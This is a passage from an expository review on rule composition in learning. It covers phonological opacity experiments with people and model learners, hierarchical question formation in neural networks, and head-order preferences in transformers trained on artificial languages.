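Both predictions assume a grammar made of rules. Many phonologists instead use Optimality Theory, in which ranked constraints determine the winner among all possible surface forms at once. Suppose the two highest constraints require vowels to match in height and forbid s before i, and two lower ones require consonants and vowels to stay as they are. For "ise", the winner is "ishi", the only candidate that satisfies both higher constraints. For "esi", it is "ese", because "eshe" changes a consonant unnecessarily. One ranking produces both transparent results in a single step, while producing "eshe" requires an addition, such as a second grammar that applies to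 the output of the first. What counts as composition in phonology therefore depends on whether the grammar contains rules or constraints.

### Kiparsky's two preferences

The linguist Paul Kiparsky proposed two biases that could make some interactions between rules easier to learn than others. In 1968 he suggested a maximal utilisation bias, under which learners favour interactions that make the greatest use of each rule. This would make feeding and counterbleeding easier. In 1971 he proposed a transparency bias, under which feeding and bleeding should be easier because speakers can see from the surface form why each rule has or has not applied.

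His evidence came from historical change, and Yang and Ellis (2021) note in *Phonological Interactions, Process Types, and Minimum Description Length Principles* that the changes went in both directions. Some languages shifted from a bleeding order to a counterbleeding order from one generation to the next, as maximal utilisation predicts. Others shifted from counterbleeding to bleeding, as transparency predicts.

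Each of Kiparsky's preferences is the opposite of one of the predictions above. Maximal utilisation favours the interactions with longer derivations, so evidence for it is evidence against a general preference for short derivations. Transparency favours the interactions that need composition in a grammar made of rules, so evidence for it counts against a general preference for avoiding composition.

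### Learning an opaque language

Marc Ettlinger tested adults on invented languages in his 2008 thesis. According to Prickett and Jarosz, each participant learned either a counterfeeding or a counterbleeding pattern, and those who learned counterfeeding did better. A preference for short derivations predicts this result, while maximal utilisation predicts the opposite. Yang and Ellis instead report that the thesis found both opaque interactions easier than the transparent ones. But Prickett and Jarosz state that it included no transparent languages, so its support for a preference for opacity is doubtful.

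A related experiment gives a clearer view of individual learners. In *The persistence and obliteration of opaque interactions*, Ettlinger, Bradlow and Wong taught 36 English speakers a language in which the prefix "ka-" meant "small" and the suffix "-il" made a plural. After a noun with e, the suffix became "-el", so the plural of "mez" was "mezel". After "ka-", an e in the noun became a, so a small mez was a "kamaz". Several small ones were "kamazel". The suffix has an e because the noun originally had one, though it no longer appears in the noun. By the definitions above, this is counterbleeding, whereas bleeding would give "kamazil". The team also used versions in which i or a had the role of e, so that a preference for one vowel would not affect the results.

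Participants heard 12 nouns in all four forms, three times each, while looking at pictures. They then chose between two versions of each word, the correct one and the one a transparent grammar would produce, and received feedback. Afterwards they answered questions about 18 new nouns without feedback. On items testing the opaque pattern, they heard a form like "kapashel" and had to choose between "pesh", the correct singular, and "pash".

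Average accuracy on the new opaque items was 52%, against 50% for guessing, but participants fell into three groups. Fourteen chose the opaque answer more often than chance, 12 consistently chose the transparent one, and 10 showed no consistent preference. The first two groups had learned the separate rules about equally well, scoring 74% and 70% on new items that needed only those rules. Only one person showed a consistent pattern on the opaque items without having learned the rules, which suggests that people who found "pesh" did so by undoing rules rather than by analogy with a word they remembered.

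Ettlinger and colleagues interpret the 12 participants who chose transparent forms as having simplified the grammar, even though feedback in training had marked such forms as wrong. But a participant who just removed "ka-" and "-el" from "kapashel" would also answer "pash". These participants may therefore have gone straight from the complex word to the singular without composing rules, so their choices are weak evidence that they preferred one rule order to another.

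### Prickett's four languages

*Learning biases in opaque interactions* (Prickett, 2017) presented an early version of an experiment that compared all four interactions. Each of 48 English speakers recruited online learned one of four "alien" languages. One rule changed t to "ch" before i, and the other deleted a vowel before another vowel. Adding both suffixes to a stem ending in t gave underlying "tai" or "tia" at the end of the word. In the feeding language, "tai" lost its a and became "ti", then "chi". In the counterfeeding language, it stopped at "ti". In the bleeding language, "tia" became "ta", and in the counterbleeding language, it became "cha".

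In each trial, participants saw a picture and chose between two recordings. They completed 108 training trials with feedback, then 108 test trials with new stems and no feedback. In this early analysis, feeding was the easiest language and counterfeeding the hardest, with bleeding and counterbleeding in between. Both of Kiparsky's preferences had a significant effect on accuracy (p = .025 for maximal utilisation and p = .019 for transparency).

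Prickett and Jarosz's journal article, *Learning biases in opaque interactions* (2020), reports more specifically that maximal utilisation affects how well people learn the individual rules, while transparency affects how well people learn the order in which they apply. Overall accuracy did not differ between the four languages. However, people who had learned the feeding or counterbleeding language did better on words where only palatalisation was relevant, and those who had learned the feeding or bleeding language did better on words where the two rules interacted.

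A simple explanation for the first effect is that people learn a rule better when they hear it more often. In the feeding and counterbleeding languages, words with both suffixes provide extra examples of t becoming "ch". The counterfeeding language has fewer examples and also some apparent exceptions, since its t stays the same before i in words with both suffixes. This could explain why counterfeeding was hardest in the early analysis, even though it needs neither a long derivation nor composition.

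The second effect, the effect of transparency, could come from people using a direct rule rather than from composition being easier than its absence. In the feeding language, a stem with both suffixes ended in "chi", like the same stem with only "-i". In the bleeding language, it ended in "ta", like the same stem with only "-a". A participant could therefore ignore the first suffix, use the form for the last one and be right every time. In the opaque languages, this shortcut always gave the wrong answer for stems ending in t.

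Reid, Melville and Farris-Trimble (2022), in *The Learning Trajectory of Phonological Opacity*, removed these identical forms because they thought words that sound alike might make the language harder to learn. They replaced vowel deletion with a harmony rule, so that every form of a noun was distinct. Of 80 university students, 43 learned a feeding language and 37 a counterbleeding one. Both rules change the word in either language, so a difference between the groups should reflect transparency.

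Most of the students learned little. Average accuracy was 60%, in a task where guessing gives 50%, and the counterbleeding group scored slightly higher than the feeding group (62.1% against 58.2%, p = .29). Reid and colleagues then analysed only the 27 people who had scored above 60%. Among these, the feeding group did better on every type of trial. Selecting people by their scores makes this comparison less reliable, and the feeding group had also received twice as many training examples of palatalisation. The statistical test that singled out words in which the rules interacted was only marginally significant (p = .095).

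Students could learn each rule without learning how the two interact. One student in the counterbleeding group got every harmony trial right and 83% of the palatalisation trials, but none of the trials that combined the rules. On those trials, the student always chose the bleeding form, even though training had repeatedly contradicted it. Both interactions were still learnable, since four students in each group scored 90% or more overall.

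### Choosing when the training data leave the order open

The experiments so far measured how easily people learn an interaction that they hear in training. An ambiguous training set is a better test of whether they prefer direct rules. Training includes words that need one rule or the other, but no words to which both could apply. The test then includes such words. Prickett and Jarosz summarise two experiments with this design.

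In the first, from 2012, Yun Jung Kim's participants tended to choose the counterfeeding form. They applied each rule where the underlying form met its conditions, without applying the second rule to the result of the first. A learner who avoids composition would do the same. However, Kim reported no statistical test of the preference. Counterfeeding also has a short derivation, so the result does not separate the two explanations.

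In the second experiment, from 2013, K. Michael Brooks, Bozena Pajak and Eric Baković found that people preferred to apply neither rule when both were relevant. Prickett and Jarosz consider this pattern unlikely to exist in any natural language. Participants may have left the word as they heard it because they were uncertain. Neither experiment found that people spontaneously chained the two rules, but both taught adults for a short time, so they don't show what a child would do after years of input.

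### What a description-length learner finds easy

Yang and Ellis asked which interactions would be easiest for an ideal MDL learner. Their program receives surface forms with their meanings, such as a root and its plural, and has to find the underlying forms and an ordered list of rules. It tries to minimise the combined size of the rules, the stored underlying forms, and any words that the learner has to memorise because the grammar fails to explain them.

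The best grammar is normally hard to find. To keep the search method from influencing the answer, Yang and Ellis used a solver that finds every grammar with the best possible trade-off between these costs. They combined the predictions of these grammars, giving shorter grammars more weight, and measured how many symbols the combined learner needed to describe words it had not seen. An interaction counted as easy if this number was low.

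For the MDL learner, feeding was easier than counterfeeding and counterbleeding was easier than bleeding, whether the other rule changed a vowel or deleted it. The learner thus shows a maximal utilisation bias, although nothing in its program refers to rule interactions. It shows no consistent preference for transparency.

One of the invented languages shows why. It has a rule that turns t into d before i. In the feeding version, the rule applies in "badi", from "bat" plus "-i", and in "badii", from "bat" plus "-e" and "-i", where the other rule has first turned the e into i. In the counterfeeding version, the second word is "batii", so the rule explains only one of the two forms. The rule adds the same complexity to both versions, but it leaves fewer words to memorise in the feeding version.

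In these languages, description length therefore favours interactions with more rule applications per word, the opposite of a preference for short derivations. It favours neither the presence nor the absence of composition, since the interactions it favours include both feeding, which needs one rule to use the other's output, and counterbleeding, which does not.

Yang and Ellis conclude that any transparency bias in people must come from how people search for a grammar, not from a preference for short descriptions. They mention an earlier MDL learner, by Ezer Rasin and colleagues, that searches at random and does favour transparent interactions. The contrast with their own learner supports their conclusion, but the two programs may differ in other ways.

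### Learners that adjust weights

Some model learners improve a grammar in small steps, as gradient descent does with a network. Nazarov and Pater (2017), in *Learning opacity in Stratal Maximum Entropy Grammar*, built one with two grammars in sequence, the first for single words and the second for whole phrases. Each grammar uses weighted constraints to score candidate pronunciations. A candidate's score H is minus the sum of the weights of the constraints it violates, and its probability is e^H divided by the sum of e^H over all candidates.

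Their first test was an opaque pattern from southern French. Vowels there are lax (like the e in English "bet") in syllables that end in a consonant, and tense (like the é in French "thé") in syllables that end in a vowel. On its own, "cette" ends in a consonant, so its vowel is lax. In the phrase "cette A" ("this letter A"), the t moves into the next syllable, but the vowel stays lax. The phrase therefore sounds different from "c'est 'ta'" ("it's 'ta'"), which has a tense vowel in the same position.

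A successful learner gives the constraint against tense vowels before a final consonant a weight of about 6.24 in the word grammar. Keeping the vowel of "cette" tense has a score of −6.24, and e^−6.24 is about 0.002. The lax vowel violates only a constraint with zero weight, so its score is 0 and e^0 is 1, which gives it a probability of 1/1.002, or nearly 100%. The phrase grammar has a high weight for leaving vowels unchanged, so it keeps the lax vowel. To find the probability of a pronunciation, the program multiplies the probabilities of the two steps in each route that leads to it, then adds the products.

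Nazarov and Pater ran the learner 100 times from random starting weights, and it learned the pattern in 96 runs. In the other four, all the weights fell to zero, and each phrase was equally likely to have a tense or lax vowel. These failures began with poor starting weights in the word grammar. While that grammar produced the wrong vowels, the learner could reduce its error by weakening the phrase grammar's tendency to preserve them. Once this tendency had disappeared, improvements in the word grammar could no longer affect the final pronunciation, so they could not reduce the error.

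The successful grammar existed in all 100 runs, so the four failures happened because the learner could not reach it. They also show a difficulty specific to composed rules, where changing the first rule helps only if the second already uses its output.

The other test used a counterbleeding pattern from Canadian English. In words like "mitre", many Canadians pronounce the diphthong differently because of the t that follows, even though the t itself becomes a quick tap that sounds more like d. The learner succeeded more reliably on a bleeding version, where the tap keeps the diphthong from changing. According to Prickett and Jarosz, the transparent version's advantage disappeared when the training data included more evidence about which grammar each rule belonged to.

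The mix of data mattered even more in Gaja Jarosz's 2016 model, which makes one change to a word at a time. When words in which the rules interacted were common, the model learned feeding and counterbleeding faster, because it had little other evidence for palatalisation. When such words were rare, it learned each rule quickly but opaque orders slowly, so feeding and bleeding were easier. With equal amounts of each kind of word, it showed no strong preference. Kiparsky's two preferences may therefore result from how the input affects a single learner, rather than from separate principles.

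### Prickett's neural network

Prickett also trained a sequence-to-sequence network on the four languages from his experiment. Such a network takes in the underlying form one sound at a time, then produces the surface form in the same way. It has no separate rules and no built-in way to order them.

In the 2017 version, the network had four hidden layers of 100 units each, and Prickett trained it 20 times on each language. It had difficulty with counterfeeding, as the human participants did, but unlike them it also had more difficulty with feeding than with bleeding and counterbleeding. The journal article reports a closer match, in which both of Kiparsky's preferences affected the network's learning. It concludes that the preferences emerge from learning and do not have to be built into the learner.

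The change between the two versions suggests that the order of difficulty depends on details of the network or its training. In the 2017 version, the network also had an easier task than the people, because Prickett gave it the underlying forms, while participants had to work them out from pictures and recordings. Like the language models in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study, the network might produce a correct answer without computing the intermediate form, so the results show which languages it learned more easily but not whether it learned a composed rule for any of them.

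Even so, difficulty with counterfeeding in both versions of the comparison would be surprising if learners simply preferred short derivations or rules that need no composition, since counterfeeding has both advantages. But it does not provide consistent evidence for palatalisation, and that consistency seems to affect learning more in these experiments, for both people and networks.

### Finding composed paths in a maze

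People also combine rules outside language, where researchers can avoid some of the complications of underlying forms. In *Simplicity guides the discovery and use of compositionality*, Rubino, Dayan and Wu asked participants to find hidden paths through mazes by moving left, right or up. Participants who made a wrong move lost a "life" and stayed where they were.

Each path in the first experiment consisted of four-move sequences, which the team calls primitives. Each maze used two of six possible primitives, arranged according to a template such as AABAB. A learner can predict a move in two steps, by using the template to find the next primitive and then using that primitive to find the next move. A learner can also predict each move directly from the one before it, using how often one move follows another.

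The 66 participants had seen the primitives beforehand and knew that each path combined two of them. They chose correctly on 74% of moves with unlimited time and on 69% with 20 seconds per maze. Even with the time limit, they did better than simulated players that used only the frequencies of single moves or of pairs of moves. They also made fewer mistakes in the middle of a primitive than at the start of one, as one would expect if they recognised the primitive and completed it.

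Time pressure reduced this advantage only slightly. If people strongly preferred rules with fewer steps, a short deadline should have pushed them further towards the direct alternative than it did. However, the instructions had told them to expect composed paths, so this experiment alone does not show that people would look for composition unprompted. In a second experiment without these instructions, the simplicity of the template still helped to predict what people did.

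### Short descriptions or easy ones?

The maze study is also relevant to why people find some composed rules simpler than others. They might prefer the rule with the shortest formal description, or the one that is easiest to process, even if a shorter description exists. Finding the shortest description can require a long search through possible rules, which would be demanding for someone with 20 seconds to finish a maze.

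Rubino and colleagues compared several measures of simplicity. One was the length of the shortest expression for a path in a "language of thought", a formal language of basic mental operations. Another, called fragment simplicity, counts the repeated or mirrored stretches of every length in a sequence, and needs no search for an overall formula. A template that starts AABAB scores 7 if the next primitive is A and 6 if it is B, so the measure predicts that people will expect A.

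The template's fragment simplicity predicted accuracy best. The shortest-expression measure came second, and adding it to the best model did not significantly improve the fit (p = .060). Participants also tended to choose the continuation with the higher fragment score, and this tendency was equally strong with and without a time limit. This remained true after the team allowed for a strong tendency to repeat the last primitive.

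The comparison favours ease of processing over formal length, but a formal language with different basic operations might have predicted behaviour better. The two measures also overlap, since repetition usually makes a sequence shorter to describe. Each one-unit increase in template simplicity, on the scale used in the analysis, raised the odds of a correct move by only about 10%.

In a third experiment, the paths had no compositional structure, but pairs of moves occurred as often as before. Fragment simplicity still best predicted what people did. Across the experiments, participants expected simpler paths than the mazes contained, so their preference for simplicity cannot have come entirely from the structure of the task.

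## Forming questions: word order or sentence structure

Children learning to ask yes-or-no questions in English have to choose between a direct rule and a composed one. These questions begin with the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", "is" or "has", so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" If the statement has two auxiliaries, the child needs a rule for choosing which one goes at the front.

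One candidate is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Linguists call this a linear rule because it depends only on the order of the words. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. This is a hierarchical rule, because a speaker can only find the main clause by grouping the words into phrases and clauses, some inside others. It is also a composed generalisation, since it uses the output of the rules that do the grouping. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, illustrate both rules with a unicorn:

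| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

"That do wait" and "who doesn't sing" are relative clauses, which describe a noun. When the clause describes the dogs, it comes at the end of the sentence, so the main auxiliary is still the first one and both rules give the same question. When it describes the unicorn, it puts another auxiliary before the main one, and the rules give different questions. A learner who has never seen a question of this second kind has an ambiguous training set.

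### The easier rule that children avoid

Charles Yang (2002), in *The Study of Language and Language Acquisition*, says the first-auxiliary rule is arguably simpler to compute than the correct one. But children seem to avoid it. In an experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987), an adult told children, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". According to Yang, no child made the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

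A general preference for short derivations predicts that error. A speaker who uses the first-auxiliary rule scans the sentence for the first auxiliary and moves it, while one who uses the main-auxiliary rule must first group "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" into a phrase.

The preference could survive if children group the words anyway to understand the sentence. The main-auxiliary rule would then add almost no work. But derivation length would no longer favour either rule, so something else would have to explain why children agree on one. Noam Chomsky proposed that children innately ignore rules that do not refer to structure. He argued that they could not have learned this from experience, because they rarely hear the questions that would refute the first-auxiliary rule. Critics such as Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz reply that children do hear some of these questions.

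Researchers can't control everything a child hears, but they can withhold every revealing question from a neural network.

### Recurrent networks

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal summary after each. The training set had 100,000 examples built from a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each statement indicated whether to repeat it or turn it into a question. The networks were then tested on forming questions from statements with a relative clause on the subject. In training, they had only repeated such statements.

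The test measured how often the question began with the main auxiliary. Most networks almost always chose one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 100% indicates the main-auxiliary rule and a score near 0% indicates the first-auxiliary rule. The team tried three kinds of recurrent unit, each without attention or with one of two kinds of it, and trained every combination 100 times. One combination failed even on familiar kinds of sentence. Of the other eight, two mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule, with median scores of 78% and 64%, and six scored between 1% and 43%.

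Small design details had large effects. Engineers often treat the GRU and the LSTM, two kinds of recurrent unit, as interchangeable, yet with the same type of attention the GRU scored 78% and the LSTM 5%. One difference is that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit, which makes counting words easier. Adding the limit to the LSTM raised its score to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered the GRU's score to 54%. Neither change affects how many steps the rules take or how long they are when written as a grammar. The effect is easier to explain as a change in reachability, because a network that counts well would find rules about word position sooner.

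A second task tested whether the successful networks generally preferred structure. Networks had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, after training on sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun were both singular or both plural. The hierarchical answer is "swims", which agrees with "zebra", and the linear answer is "swim", which agrees with "yaks". All the networks that read words in sequence followed the nearest noun, including the two that had done well on questions. So whatever had led those two to the main auxiliary was specific to questions.

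Only one design followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on verbs. McCoy and colleagues gave it the correct grouping of every sentence, and it combined the words according to that grouping. With an incorrect grouping, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. Marking the correct groups with brackets in the text did not give an ordinary GRU a hierarchical preference.

Both the tree-shaped network and an ordinary GRU could learn either question rule perfectly from unambiguous examples, so the networks differed in their biases rather than in which rules they could represent. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need built-in sentence structure to generalise as people do, at least when it learns from text alone.

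### Transformers that change rules late

Early studies of transformers reached a similar conclusion. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argue that those studies stopped training too soon. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on the same question task for 300,000 steps, with ten runs at each depth. At the best depth, when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence stopped improving, average accuracy on the revealing questions was still below 40%. Earlier researchers would have stopped training at that point, but with further training the average rose to roughly 80–90%.

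The team calls this structural grokking, from "grokking", an existing term for when a network fits its training data early and starts to generalise much later. Structural grokking happened mostly in networks of intermediate depth, and rarely or never in very shallow or very deep ones.

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The resemblance was strongest at the depth that generalised best. The size of the weights, which other researchers had linked to grokking, grew at every depth and did not predict how well a network generalised. A tree-like computation is better evidence for a composed rule than correct answers are, but it is still indirect, because the measure covers how the network combines words and not how it picks an auxiliary.

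### Predicting the statement as well as the question

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed another difference between the studies. McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks only on the words of the answer. Murty and colleagues had trained language models, which predict every word from the words before it, including those of the original statement. Suppose the statement and its task marker take up 11 positions and the question takes up the next 10. If p(sᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct word at position i, the two errors are:

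- for a language model, −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂) + … + log p(s₂₁)]
- for a network trained on the answer, −[log p(s₁₂) + … + log p(s₂₁)]

The team compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five runs each. Only language modelling led to high scores on all five tasks. Models trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions, and some runs reached 100%. A recurrent network trained as a language model also learned the main-auxiliary rule for questions, so McCoy and colleagues' results depended on the objective as well as the type of network.

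A network can learn the main-auxiliary rule without being trained to predict the statement. When the team trained a 12-layer transformer only on the answer, but otherwise in the same way, three of five runs learned the rule perfectly. Still, learning how words group together helps a network more when it has to predict whole statements. It can then use those groupings to form questions with little extra learning, as a child can with the groupings it uses to understand sentences.

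Ahuja and colleagues also found that a network could hold both rules at once. They took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30%, and searched for attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) to switch off, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Switching off one set left a network that scored 100%, and switching off another left one that scored 0%. In networks saved during training, they could find the linear version from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both remained for most of training.

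The search for these heads used 100 of the revealing questions, so it might have created a rule that the network didn't have. But the same search found neither rule in networks with random weights, and it found no linear version after the team added 10,000 training examples that contradicted the first-auxiliary rule. Accuracy therefore seems to rise late mostly because a different rule starts to determine the answer, well after the network has learned both. This doesn't explain every case, since networks with one head per layer averaged about 70% although the search usually found neither rule in them.

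### How more steps can mean a shorter description

By itself, "move the first auxiliary" is a shorter rule than one that depends on phrases and clauses. But a language model also has to describe statements, and when that description is counted too, the model with phrases and clauses can be the shorter one.

A phrase like "the newts by the zebra" can be a subject or an object. A hierarchical grammar describes such phrases once and uses that description in both positions. A linear grammar builds a sentence word by word, and each of its rules has to specify what can come next. Because a verb follows a subject, while the sentence may end after an object, the linear grammar needs a separate copy of its noun-phrase rules for each position. It needs more copies if it must also track whether the subject was singular. The hierarchical grammar saves rules by reusing one description, as in Input Generalisation,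 and it saves more when the phrases are more varied.

Ahuja and colleagues calculated this saving for sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims", but not for questions, because describing pairs of sentences requires more complicated grammars. They wrote four grammars by hand: a hierarchical one, a linear one, one that lists every sentence type (a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb), and a loose one that lets any category follow any other.

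They compared the grammars with Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a grammar G given the data D is proportional to p(G) × p(D | G). The term p(G) is higher for simpler grammars. For instance, n abstract categories contribute a factor of 0.5ⁿ, the same formula that Biberauer and Roberts use for parameter settings. The negative logarithm of the product is the sum −log p(G) − log p(D | G), which is the total description length.

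| Grammar | 120 sentence types: grammar + data | 12 sentence types: grammar + data |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
| Linear | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List of sentence types | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| Any category after any other | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar gives the shortest total. Describing the data takes 23 more units than with the linear grammar, but describing the grammar itself takes 252 fewer. With only 12 types, there is less structure to reuse, and the loose grammar gives the shortest total. Changing how strongly p(G) penalises complexity did not alter these results.

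Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers on 50,000 sentences of each kind. Those trained on 120 sentence types made the main verb agree with its subject almost every time, while those trained on 12 types did so only about half the time, which indicates no preference for either rule. The amount of text was the same, so the difference in results came from the variety of sentence types.

The results fit a preference for short descriptions, but they come from only two sets of sentence types. With 12 types, the hierarchical grammar is still slightly shorter than the linear one, so a learner choosing only between those two should have leaned towards it. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the lack of preference to the loose grammar's advantage over both.

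Extending the explanation to questions takes a further assumption, because a learner could use a hierarchical grammar for statements and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues point out that evidence from one construction helps with another only if the learner treats them in a unified way. Their networks mostly didn't treat them that way. When they trained a GRU on both tasks and made the verb task unambiguously hierarchical, its score on questions rose only from 1% to 9%. Those networks learned only from the words of the answer, so a language model might share more between tasks.

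### The mixture of sentences and the luck of the run

Qin and colleagues tested which sentences matter by changing only the statements that a transformer had to repeat, while the questions remained ambiguous. Some statements were centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were right-branching, with any relative clause at the end.

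Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the main-auxiliary rule. When all the repeated statements were centre-embedded, most runs strongly favoured it. In a right-branching sentence, the subject and its auxiliary are adjacent, so a rule about neighbouring words can predict one from the other. A relative clause of varying length separates them, and a linear grammar then needs many extra rules to make the same prediction. The result therefore fits the description-length explanation, although the team did not calculate description lengths.

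These findings also weaken Chomsky's argument. A child who hears statements like "The dog that is barking is hungry" may be able to learn the right rule without hearing the matching question or having an innate ban on linear rules. However, the networks learned from tens of thousands of artificial sentences with a tiny vocabulary, so the findings show that the rule can be learned this way but not that children do so.

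Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the random seed. Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of five mixtures and tested them every 2,000 steps. They measured instability as the average change in accuracy between consecutive tests. Every run that stabilized finished at 0% or 100% on the revealing questions, while the others kept switching between the rules. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence remained steady in every run, so ordinary test results would not have revealed the difference.

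Few networks may therefore score close to the average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, when 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, most six-layer transformers scored 100% but some scored 0%, while three-layer transformers clustered around 70%. Similar averages can thus come from networks that score at opposite extremes or from networks that are all inconsistent.

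The variety of sentence structures also affected the outcome. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different structures, the networks applied the main-auxiliary rule to those structures but not to new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general rule. This is consistent with Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of 12 and 120 sentence types.

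Qin and colleagues disagree with Murty and colleagues about structural grokking, in which a network changes rule late in training. Qin and colleagues attribute it to competition between training statements that favour different rules. When nearly all the statements favoured one rule, their networks learned it without a gradual switch. Murty and colleagues used the standard training set, which contains both kinds of statement, so their long training runs may have been necessary only because of this mixture.

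### Rules outside the test

The experiments above compare two rules, but a network may have learned a third. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, show this with a task on which Kharitonov and Chaabouni had reported that transformers prefer hierarchical rules. The training set has four examples. In two of them, "aaaaaaaaa" gives "a" and "aaaabaaaa" gives "b", and the other two swap the letters. All four fit the rule of choosing the middle letter, which is hierarchical if the letters around it form nested pairs. They also fit the rules of choosing the fifth letter or the rarest one.

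In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test items, the middle letter was also always the rarest. Wilson and Frank added strings like "abaaa", where the middle letter is "a" and the rarest is "b". Of 100 transformers, 79 chose the rarest letter whenever the two rules gave different answers and none consistently followed the hierarchical rule, so the apparent preference for structure was actually a preference for counting.

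Questions allow similar shortcuts. A learner could move the first auxiliary that does not directly follow "who" or "that". This produces the right question from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" without grouping any words into phrases. The shortcut fails for "My unicorn who the dogs do see does move", because the first "do" follows "dogs" and would be moved by mistake. Only sentences of that kind can distinguish the shortcut from the main-auxiliary rule.

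### What speech to children contains

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that language models can learn hierarchical structure even from the amount of text a child might realistically encounter, but says the evidence on how children learn is still tentative. Findings conflict on whether child-directed speech helps. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that transformers needed far less child-directed speech than Wikipedia text to develop a hierarchical preference. Padovani and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage of child-directed language for learning syntax.

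Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, study how predictably verbs in the input occur with particular subjects. "Barks" often occurs with "dog" and rarely with "couch". This pattern could help a learner connect the verb with its subject in "the dog on the couch barks", even though both nouns are singular and the sentence therefore fits both agreement rules.

The team trained small transformers on such ambiguous sentences. They made the probability of a verb's r-th most common subject proportional to 1/r^α, so a higher α made the subjects more predictable. When α was low, the networks failed to pick out the subject from other nouns. When it was high, they memorised particular subject-verb pairs and did badly on new ones. When α was about 1.4, they were nearly perfect, even with new pairs and misleading nouns nearby.

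Hobbs and McCoy then analysed 4.7 million of adults' utterances to English-speaking children and found that an α of 1.43 best fitted the subjects of the 100 most common verbs. The two numbers may be close partly by luck, since the artificial language had only 40 nouns and 40 verbs, and the team does not draw strong conclusions from the similarity. Children, and networks trained on speech to children, still sometimes make a verb agree with the wrong noun. Helpful word pairings may therefore give learners evidence for the hierarchical rule without making them apply it reliably.

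## Word orders and word meanings that networks find easy

Input Generalisation applies to whole languages as well as to single constructions such as questions. It predicts that a learner who has put verbs after their objects will put other heads last too. Linguists call a language harmonic if it uses one head order throughout. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, point out that the world's languages cluster near the consistently head-first and head-last extremes. They relate this to a human bias towards consistent order, which Jennifer Culbertson and Elissa Newport reported in child learners in 2015.

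The most direct test would be to train a network only on phrases like "apples eat" and check whether it predicts "Mary-of pictures". Studies with artificial languages have mostly addressed the easier question of whether networks learn harmonic languages better than mixed ones when the training data includes every construction.

### Languages that differ only in order

English and Japanese differ in head order, but also in subject marking and verb agreement. If a network does better on one language, any of these differences could be responsible. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, avoided this problem by deriving 64 languages from one grammar.

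Their grammar is a list of rules for expanding phrases into smaller parts, with a probability for each rule. One rule expands a verb phrase into a verb and its object, for example, and another adds an adjective to a noun. A program applies the rules until only words remain, and the words themselves are invented. Six switches then set the order of the parts. With English words, the settings look like this:

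| Switch | Head-last | Head-first |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | apples eat | eat apples |
| Preposition and noun | table on | on table |
| Adjective and noun | small cat | cat small |
| Relative clause and noun | drinks milk that cat | cat that drinks milk |
| "That" and the clause it introduces | it rains that | that it rains |
| Subject and verb phrase | cats sleep | sleep cats |

Six switches with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 languages. Every sentence appears in all 64 languages with the same words and structure. A network that had learned the grammar perfectly would therefore predict the sentences equally well in each language, so any difference in difficulty must come from the network.

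Perplexity is the measure of difficulty, and it is lower when the network predicts the text better. For a text of n words, it is [p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)]^(−1/n), where p(xᵢ) is the probability the network gives the i-th word. If a network gives every word a probability of 1/40, its perplexity is 40.

### Is one head order easier than a mixture?

White and Cotterell trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs on each of the 64 languages, with 8,000 training sentences per network. The LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity on every language. The transformers had much lower perplexity on some languages than on others, but whether a language was harmonic did not explain the difference.

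A statistical model separated the effect of each switch from the effect of two switches having the same direction. For most pairs, matching directions had little effect on perplexity, whereas a preference for harmonic languages should have lowered it. Matching noticeably lowered perplexity for two pairs, both involving the subject, and raised it for three, including the pair of verb–object order and relative clauses. The transformers also did about equally well on languages with subject–object–verb order (SOV), the most common order, and object–verb–subject order (OVS), one of the rarest.

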